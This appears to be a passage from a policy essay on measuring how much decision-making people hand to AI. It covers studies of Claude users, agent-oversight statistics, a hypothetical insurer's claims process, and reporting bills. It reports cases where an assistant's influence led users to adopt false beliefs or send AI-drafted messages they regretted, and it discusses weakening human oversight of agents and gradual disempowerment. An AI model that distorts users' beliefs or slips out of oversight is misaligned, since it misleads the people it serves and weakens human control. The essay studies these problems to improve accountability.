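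In a smaller number of conversations, the researchers found signs that a distortion had actually occurred. About 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a false belief and apparently acting on it. Another 0.018% showed distorted actions, as when a user sent a partner a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it because it didn't sound like them. The researchers think both figures are probably minimums, because people don't always notice such a change, and those who do may not return to the chat to mention it.

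The finding that severe cases are rare is fairly safe, but the exact rates are uncertain because they depend on a classifier that has passed only a lenient test. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. But there are only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation except the severe ones. Small errors also distort the rates of rare events more. The rate for severe reality distortion, 0.076%, amounts to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes.

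Anthropic keeps conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in a different sample, made up of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have begun to defer to Claude more, or the mix of rated conversations may have changed. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering, the share is 2%. If better models then eliminate 500 complaints about failed tasks, the same 20 conversations make up 4% of the remaining 500. Anthropic mentions this possibility among several others and can't tell which is right.

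Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's moral judgments or scripts, but those who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. User satisfaction is a poor check on disempowerment because a company that relied on it would count some of the worst cases as successes.

The study deliberately excludes some losses that matter for influence over institutions. It doesn't treat the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to understand the world or act on their values. That is reasonable for someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In Boudreaux's account, though, lost skills are one reason people might be unable to take back control. The study also covers only the people who talk to Claude. If a bank officer refuses a loan on Claude's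 advice, the study would not count the applicant's loss, because she is not the user.

*Who's in Charge?* proposes a link to gradual disempowerment. It argues that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI systems before they have to compete with autonomous AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work no longer reflects what the people in them value, a growing part of the economy and culture will drift away from human values. This is plausible, but the rates in the study aren't evidence for or against it, because the highest ones come from conversations about relationships and health, while the argument is about competition at work.

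### How users oversee agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the published figures closest to the override rates Boudreaux wants. Anthropic looked at how often Claude Code users approve its actions in advance and how often they interrupt it. A *turn* runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
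|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may act without step-by-step approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but they let it work and intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

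However, the two rows of the table measure different things and may describe different sessions. Suppose experienced users approve everything in advance in 40% of their sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 9%, as in the table, but nobody is supervising the sessions in which Claude has the most freedom. The interruption rate for those sessions alone would distinguish this case from Anthropic's interpretation.

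How often people interrupt an agent also depends on how good the agent is. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop probably reflects fewer mistakes by Claude at least as much as less supervision.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who wants to follow along usually can. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before declining somewhat as the number of users doubled.

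Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending an email) by agents that other companies build on Claude. Claude judged that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop, meaning that a person was involved in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible. People were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, which probably leave the agent the most to decide, compared with 87% for the simplest. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

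Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a failed test can expose a mistake. The sample also counts each call separately, so an agent that edits a file 200 times has 200 times the weight of one that makes a single important decision. The figure for human involvement could be too low, because Anthropic can't observe whether a customer reviews the result later, or too high, because it can't observe whether the person who approves an action has read it.

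The figure for irreversible actions has a similar problem. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which nobody can take back. A bank's refusal of a loan might well count as reversible, because the bank could reconsider. A record of tool calls would not show whether anyone at the bank ever does.

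## What is missing, and what would fill each gap

The main sources count different things at different intervals, and few of them come close to measuring delegation.

| Source | Whom it counts | What counts as use | How often | Who controls the data | Nearest item to delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Users of Claude | A conversation or API request | Several reports a year | Anthropic | Automation share and autonomy score |
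| OpenAI Signals | Consumer users of ChatGPT | A message | Quarterly | OpenAI | Share of "doing" messages |
| OpenAI's Codex study | Codex users and OpenAI's staff | A request to Codex | Once, in 2026 | OpenAI | Estimated length of requested tasks |
| US Census Bureau | Firms with employees, except farms | AI in any business function, last two weeks | Every two weeks | Census Bureau | Tasks taken over from employees (supplement only) |
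| Eurostat | Firms with ten or more employees, except banks and insurers | Any of eight technologies | Yearly | National statistical offices | Automating workflows or assisting decisions |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Americans aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI "for your job" | Quarterly | Academic economists | Daily use |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US executives | Any of seven technologies | Once by April 2026 | Atlanta Fed | Hours of use a week |
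| OECD database | Firms in reporting countries | National definitions | Yearly | OECD, from national offices | Eurostat's workflow item |
| Stanford AI Index | Whoever its sources count | Varies by source | Yearly | Stanford, from others | McKinsey's stages of agent use |

Researchers tend to ask least often the questions that come closest to measuring delegation. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but it has asked in only two winters whether AI took over tasks from employees. Allen notes that the Atlanta Fed had put its AI questions to executives just once, so the answers can't show a trend.

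### An insurer in three stages

Suppose an American insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and employs 100 adjusters to decide how much to pay on each claim. Its software calls Claude through the API.

- At the *summary* stage, Claude summarises each file, and an adjuster reads the summary and decides.
- At the *approval* stage, Claude recommends a payment in a line or two. Twenty adjusters handle 100 claims a day each and approve 98% of the recommendations unchanged.
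- At the *appeal* stage, the software pays whatever Claude recommends, and five adjusters hear appeals from dissatisfied customers.

| Measure | Summary stage | Approval stage | Appeal stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's main question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Census Bureau's supplement | AI enhances an employee's task | Probably the same | AI performs a task an employee used to do |
| Eurostat's workflow item, if it covered insurers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
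| Survey of workers | Adjusters use AI | Adjusters use AI | Remaining adjusters may not |
| Anthropic's automation share | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Anthropic's autonomy score | Low | Probably higher | Same as at the approval stage |
| Output tokens per claim | About 400 | About 50 | About 50 |

Three of the measures stay the same throughout. The Census Bureau's supplement would detect the last step if it ran that year. Even then, the insurer would probably report that AI had taken over "a small number" of tasks, because settling claims counts as one task.

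Two measures fall as AI takes over the work, when they should rise. Token use falls by seven eighths when Claude switches from summarising to recommending. In the survey of workers, AI use among adjusters drops from 100% to zero if the five adjusters who hear appeals read the files themselves.

Anthropic's logs would look the same at the approval and appeal stages because Claude produces the same text at both. The stages differ in whether the insurer's own software waits for an adjuster to click "approve."

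The insurer's claims records contain what the other sources lack, but the share of payments that people change could still mislead if reported alone. At the approval stage, people change 2% of the recommended payments. At the appeal stage, if 3% of customers appeal and adjusters change half of those payments, people change 1.5% of all payments. The two rates are close, even though a person looks at every claim at the approval stage and only 3 in 100 at the appeal stage. Appeals also mostly correct underpayments, since few customers complain that an insurer paid them too much.

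Some organisations have proposed ways to collect better data. Where no proposer is named for a remedy, it is an untested suggestion.

### Who may decide, and who may overrule

The closest published figures are Anthropic's, which measure how often a person is involved in an agent's actions, but they cover only one company's models and don't cover the final decision. Employers know more, and New York may soon require them to report some of it.

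The bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers publicly traded companies and any business with more than 50 employees. Every March they would have to describe what they use AI for, how often, and "any human oversight". The state legislature passed it in June, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had apparently neither signed nor vetoed it by early December.

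The item on oversight is unusual and valuable, but a general description could hide the difference between the summary stage and the approval stage, because the insurer could truthfully write "an adjuster decides every claim" at both. The bill also doesn't list oversight among the topics the state's public report must cover, including effects on employment and the objectives of AI use. However, the state labour department would design the forms and could add requirements, so it could ask for numbers.

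Three numbers would show much more, for whichever decision AI affects most:

1. In what share of cases does a person examine the case before the decision takes effect?
2. In what share does that person depart from the AI's recommendation?
3. What share of decisions does a person reverse afterwards?

At the approval stage, the insurer would report that a person examined 100% of cases and departed from the AI's output in 2%. At the appeal stage, it would report zero for both, and 1.5% for reversals. The hospital whose AI shortlisted five of 400 applicants would have to report that a person examined 1.25% of the applications, which none of the existing sources would show.

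These numbers would not show whether the adjusters think before they approve. To find out, the insurer could give a random 1% of claims to adjusters who can't see the recommendation. If they chose a different payment from Claude's in 15% of those claims, while adjusters who saw the recommendation changed it in only 2%, then adjusters who see the recommendation would be accepting Claude's payment in about 13 claims in 100 where they would otherwise have chosen a different one. Claude might be right about most of the 13, but the insurer would know that its adjusters were deferring.

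The obvious obstacle is the work involved. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* opposes the bill as overly broad, logistically unfeasible and duplicative. The objection is strong against some of the bill's other items, such as an estimate of how many positions a firm has left unfilled "in full or in part" because of AI, which a manager would have to guess. It is weaker against counts of approvals and reversals, which a large insurer's software can produce automatically.

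Human review is hard to define. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a law firm's overview of new rules, describes a Colorado law under which people who receive an unfavourable decision, for example about a job, could request "meaningful human review". At a hearing on the draft rules in October 2026, participants asked what would make a review meaningful and when a system "materially influences" a decision. Anyone designing a survey on delegation would have to answer the same questions. The law is due to take effect in January 2027, but a federal court has stayed its enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. If the law survives, Colorado could ask employers how many reviews people requested and how many changed the decision.

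Developers could also test for the problem before they release a model. Moon and Boudreaux point out that existing evaluations cover what AI systems can do and whether they are safe, but not how they change who makes decisions. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the mix of people and AI systems in a decision as a dimension of risk, alongside reliability and security. Such tests could show that a model tends to narrow the options it presents, but not how a particular insurer uses the model.

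### How much is at stake

A count of decisions gives a refused mortgage the same weight as a room booking. Anthropic's estimate of how many agent actions are irreversible comes closest to measuring stakes, but it would probably classify a mortgage refusal as reversible.

The amount of money is an obvious measure for the insurer. Suppose it lets AI settle only claims below $1,000, and of every 100 claims, 90 are for $500 and 10 are for $20,000. AI then settles 90% of claims but only 18% of their value ($45,000 of $245,000). Either figure would be accurate on its own, but a regulator should ask for both.

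Money doesn't measure the importance of some decisions well, since $500 may matter more to a poor household than $20,000 to a company. Lawmakers have started to sort decisions by their effect on people. According to Sheppard, a Connecticut law covers AI's role in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, but excludes scheduling and changes in job tasks. A statistical office could use a similar list and ask employers about each kind of decision separately. The answers would be less precise than dollar amounts, but employers could compile them without estimating the dollar value of a dismissal.

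Payment records are another possible source. Banks could mark each payment that an AI agent makes without anyone's approval, which would provide the data on unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues want. But a bank can do this only if it knows an agent made the payment, and a customer who gives an agent her password may not tell the bank. Banks and insurers would probably treat the results as trade secrets unless a regulator published only totals for the industry.

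### AI that no single developer can observe

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers, so its developer has no record of what it does. Business surveys come closest to covering such use because they ask about AI from any supplier. But respondents can report only the AI use they know about. For example, the owner of a garage may not realise that her booking software now uses a language model to decide which customers get the morning appointments.

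It would be easier for a statistical office to survey a few hundred large software suppliers on how many of their customers have turned on AI features that act without approval. Suppliers would want to keep these figures from competitors, but statistical offices already handle confidential business data and publish only totals.

From October 2027, the Connecticut law will require employers to notify applicants and employees before using AI in a significant employment decision. According to Sheppard, the notice must include the system's purpose and trade name. If employers also filed these notices with the state, researchers could count how many employers rely on the same product. Researchers can't get this count from one developer's logs, and it matters because an applicant whom the system rejects at one company may face the same system at others.

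Agents that call other agents create a different gap. A retailer's purchasing agent might ask a supplier's sales agent for a price, and the sales agent might ask a haulier's agent about delivery. If the three agents run on models from different developers, each developer has a record of only part of the exchange and may count it as a separate task. None of the developers can tell that one instruction from the retailer started the whole exchange, or that nobody has looked at the result.

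The chain could be reconstructed if every request carried an identifier for the instruction that started it. Developers would have to agree on a format. The identifier would also make it easier to monitor people's private dealings, so it should probably expire after a short time. Anyone running an open-weight model could leave the identifier off, so the records would cover legitimate businesses better than fraudsters.

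### Governments, politics and culture

The Census Bureau and Eurostat surveys cover businesses, so they would not show how far governments rely on AI. New York has begun to collect some of this information. Williams reports in *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Government AI Safeguards* that Hochul has signed a measure requiring public bodies, from police forces to school districts, to disclose details of the AI systems they use and how they try to prevent bias.

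A list of systems still measures adoption more than delegation. A more informative entry for a benefits office would show how many claims the system handled in a year, how many refusals a person examined before they took effect, and how many appeals succeeded. The office could produce these numbers itself, and a public auditor could check a sample. Police and security agencies would probably ask for exemptions, and granting them would leave out some of the decisions that matter most.

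AI may influence political decisions by choosing what politicians read. Suppose a ministry receives 50,000 responses to a consultation and has an AI system summarise them in three pages. The minister still makes the decision, but based on arguments the system selected. The ministry could publish how many responses people had read and let outsiders compare the summary with a random sample of responses. This would take little work where the responses are already public. Private advice is much harder to observe, because a politician who asks a chatbot how to vote doesn't have to tell anyone.

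Counting works made by AI would exaggerate its influence on culture. If AI produced 90% of new songs but they attracted 1% of listening, people would still mostly hear human music. Streaming services could instead report AI-made songs' share of listening time, and how much of that listening came from the service's automatic recommendations rather than the listener's own choice. The services have the listening data, but they rely on uploaders to say how they made their songs, and some have good reason to lie.

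### Whether people could take the work back

Most existing data on lost skills come from people's own assessments. Moon and Boudreaux note that an organisation could restore human decision-making only if it had kept the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

The insurer could hold an annual drill in which it switches off Claude for a day and has its adjusters settle claims unaided. At the summary stage, each adjuster settled 20 claims a day. Even if the five who remain at the appeal stage have lost no skill, they could settle only 100 of the 2,000 claims that arrive daily. The insurer could calculate that without a drill, but the drill would show whether the adjusters still make good decisions and whether anyone remembers how to use the old system.

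A regulator could require such drills of insurers, banks and hospitals, as financial regulators already require stress tests. They would be expensive, and customers might have to wait longer for their money. A cheaper version would give adjusters a few hundred old claims each year and record how long they take and how often they agree with a panel of experts. This would measure skill well but would not reveal a shortage of staff. Either way, companies are unlikely to publish bad results voluntarily.

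Staff numbers alone would exaggerate the problem in some industries. An accountancy firm that can no longer add up its clients' books by hand has lost little, because it can quickly buy different software. The insurer could also replace Claude with another company's model. That would make it less dependent on one supplier, but AI would still be settling the claims instead of people.

### Questions that stay the same

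Gradual change is hard to detect when the survey questions keep changing. Eurostat's common questionnaire comes closest to solving this, and the St. Louis Fed post expresses hope that American and European surveys will converge on methods that make comparison easier. The post also praises the Census Bureau for experimenting, which is fair as long as the Bureau keeps asking the old question alongside the new one for a while.

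Members of Congress have proposed adding AI to other official surveys. According to the Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*, nine senators asked the statistical agencies to consider three:

| Survey | What it covers | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Households, monthly | Supplements focused on AI |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Employers, monthly and annually | Hires, job postings and layoffs directly related to AI |
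| National Longitudinal Survey | The same people over many years | Questions related to AI |

The last may be the most useful for studying influence, although it would take years to produce useful results. Because it follows the same people, it could show whether those who hand over more of their work to AI later lose skills, pay or authority, which a survey that draws new respondents each time can't show.

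Two bills would require such work. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would add questions about how people use AI at work to federal surveys, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Banks introduced it in December 2025 and argued for it at a Senate hearing in July 2026. The AWARE Act, *H. R. 9381* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would direct the Bureau of Labor Statistics to report on AI in the workplace. The Office of Rep. Tim Walberg, the bill's sponsor, argues that there is no consistent or timely way to measure how employers use AI.

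The AWARE Act has progressed further. The CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts* reports that a House committee approved it by 19 votes to 14 on 25 June 2026. The Bureau would have up to 18 months after enactment to begin, so even if the bill became law in January 2027, collection might not start until July 2028. By then many large firms may have moved well beyond the equivalent of the insurer's summary stage, and there would be no earlier baseline to compare them with.

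Official questions would stay useful for longer if they were about decisions rather than technologies. For example, "Did a person examine this application before you rejected it?" will mean the same thing in ten years, whatever people call the software. The question would also cover decisions made by older scoring formulas, which is an advantage because those formulas also remove people from decisions.

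### Independent access to the logs

Developers hold the most detailed data on delegation, and outsiders can't check it. In April 2026 two senators introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would let AI companies and their business customers submit totals from such data to the Labor Department. The department would then publish a combined database. The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its supporters.

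That support is easier to understand because the bill would demand little of companies. Participation is voluntary, and federal agencies may not draw any adverse conclusion about a company that declines. The bill suggests that companies report AI use by broad activity (such as writing or coding), by place, by age group and over time. Companies could offer more, but none of these figures would show whether a person approved what the AI did.

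The bill also leaves out much of the use that matters here. It excludes systems that a company designs mainly for its own use, such as a claims system that an insurer builds for itself, and it bars companies from submitting anything protected by a customer contract. These rules reasonably protect trade secrets, but they would tend to keep business decisions out of the database while leaving consumer chats in.

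Because the department could not attribute any published figure to a company, readers could mistake a change in which companies report for a change in how people use AI. Suppose coding makes up 60% of use at one developer and 20% at another of equal size, for a combined figure of 40%. If the first developer withdraws, the figure drops to 20%, although nobody has changed what they do with AI. Readers would need to know at least how many companies took part each quarter and how much use they represented.

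The data would be at least three months old, which hardly matters for a slow trend. A bigger weakness is that the bill gives the department no power to inspect the logs. The department could go to court over a "knowing and willful misrepresentation", but without inspections it would seldom discover one.

The Labor Department is also planning an online hub for public and private data on AI and work, an idea from President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. An official told FedScoop (*Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*) that the hub would include data that companies had never shared before. He expected it to launch within months but gave no date.

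Outsiders need access to conversations, not just totals, to check the classifiers. The developer could keep the logs on its own computers and let approved researchers run their own classifiers there. Researchers could export only statistics about large groups, and a statistical agency would review each table before release. If another company's classifier found much less automation in the same conversations, readers would know to trust the published share less.

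Privacy is the strongest objection, since people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Researchers could start with traffic from business customers who agree to take part. That sample would not be representative, but it would include decisions about other people, which the consumer data lack.

### Whether institutions still respond to people

None of the sources in the opening table measures whether organisations respond to what people want, although this is close to the centre of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. An insurer, for example, might have people examine every claim and still ignore what its customers want. The nearest proposal is from Kulveit and colleagues, who call for tracking how well democratic mechanisms affect outcomes but give no method.

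One approach is to measure whether, and how quickly, institutions respond to public pressure. If customers repeatedly complain that an insurer refuses claims for burst pipes, a complaints body could record whether the insurer changes the rule and how long after the hundredth similar complaint it does so. For governments, researchers could extend existing work that compares what voters want with what governments then do, and test whether the link between the two weakens faster in agencies that delegate more to AI.

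The answers would come slowly and be open to dispute. A government may ignore voters because of a recession, a court ruling or a lobbyist, and it may satisfy them only because they already agree with it. A benefits office that uses AI to answer complaints faster could also become more responsive, as those who doubt the hypothesis would expect. The comparison therefore needs years of data from before heavy delegation began. Public bodies hold some of this data in old complaints and appeals, and could at least stop deleting them.

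An experiment could give faster results. An ombudsman could randomly assign local offices to handle complaints through AI or through staff, send them all similar test complaints, and record how often a valid complaint changes the outcome. With random assignment, differences between the offices would not explain the result. The experiment would have to be small because it would take staff time away from real complaints.

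### Laws and bills that count jobs

Most official proposals so far concern jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills in Congress in the year to 15 March 2026 that explicitly address AI's effects on the labour market. Several states have already changed their rules on the notices employers file before mass layoffs. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) describes the main examples, as does Sheppard. The federal bill that goes furthest in this direction is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

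| Measure | What it would record | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether a layoff is related to AI | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether AI or other technology contributed to a mass layoff | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Mass layoffs caused by AI, with a quarterly state summary | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
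| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs at major companies and federal agencies | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and in the House in June 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Mass layoffs in which AI is a "substantial factor" | Draft published in June 2026 |

None of the federal bills appears to have become law. As of 3 August 2026, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, concerned intimate images published without consent.

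New York's experience suggests that layoff notices will not reveal much. In the year after the state added its question, no employer cited AI. Yet Giella quotes figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas showing that employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts, or 21% of the total, in the first 11 months of 2026. The two counts cover different places and different kinds of announcement, but a true figure of zero for New York is hard to believe. Companies may want to tell investors that AI is saving money but prefer not to tell a labour department.

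GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. When the insurer goes from 100 adjusters to 20, claims may also have fallen and a rival may have undercut its prices. Connecticut's wording, "a contributing factor", is easier to answer honestly than a question about the cause, but it would count layoffs in which AI played a small part the same as layoffs AI caused entirely.

Even perfect data on layoffs would be weak evidence about AI's influence. If the insurer moved its 80 spare adjusters into sales, it would report no layoffs, even though AI would have the same role in its claims. Experts quoted in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) expect changed tasks to be a bigger effect than mass unemployment. If they are right, much of the change will happen within jobs that still exist.

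### The case for better adoption data first

There is a good argument for measuring adoption accurately before attempting any of this, because a firm that uses no AI can't delegate work to it, and adoption therefore limits how far delegation can have spread among firms. Most American firms still report no AI use, and estimates of adoption from official surveys and central banks differ by tens of percentage points. Allen adds that surveys don't easily separate incidental use of AI from use that matters, and better questions about adoption could fix that.

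New questions also have drawbacks. Few businesses answer the Census Bureau's survey now, and a longer form could discourage more of them. Respondents who misunderstood "producing goods or services" would probably not find "meaningful human review" any clearer. A badly worded question about delegation could produce years of precise but useless data.

The argument is convincing for most firms. A florist who uses a chatbot to write product descriptions has little to report about overrides, so the yes-or-no question is enough for her. The argument is much weaker for the institutions that make the most decisions about other people. The insurer answered yes at the summary stage and had no way to report anything it handed over later. As more large firms reach that point, researchers will learn less from their adoption rate each year. A single insurer or benefits agency can also decide millions of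 cases, so a low adoption rate among firms does not mean that few people are affected.

As a compromise, statistical offices could keep a short, stable adoption question for all organisations and ask only the few hundred largest insurers, banks, employers and public agencies how many cases a person examined, changed or reversed. Many of these large organisations already have the numbers in their software, and small businesses would have no extra questions to answer.
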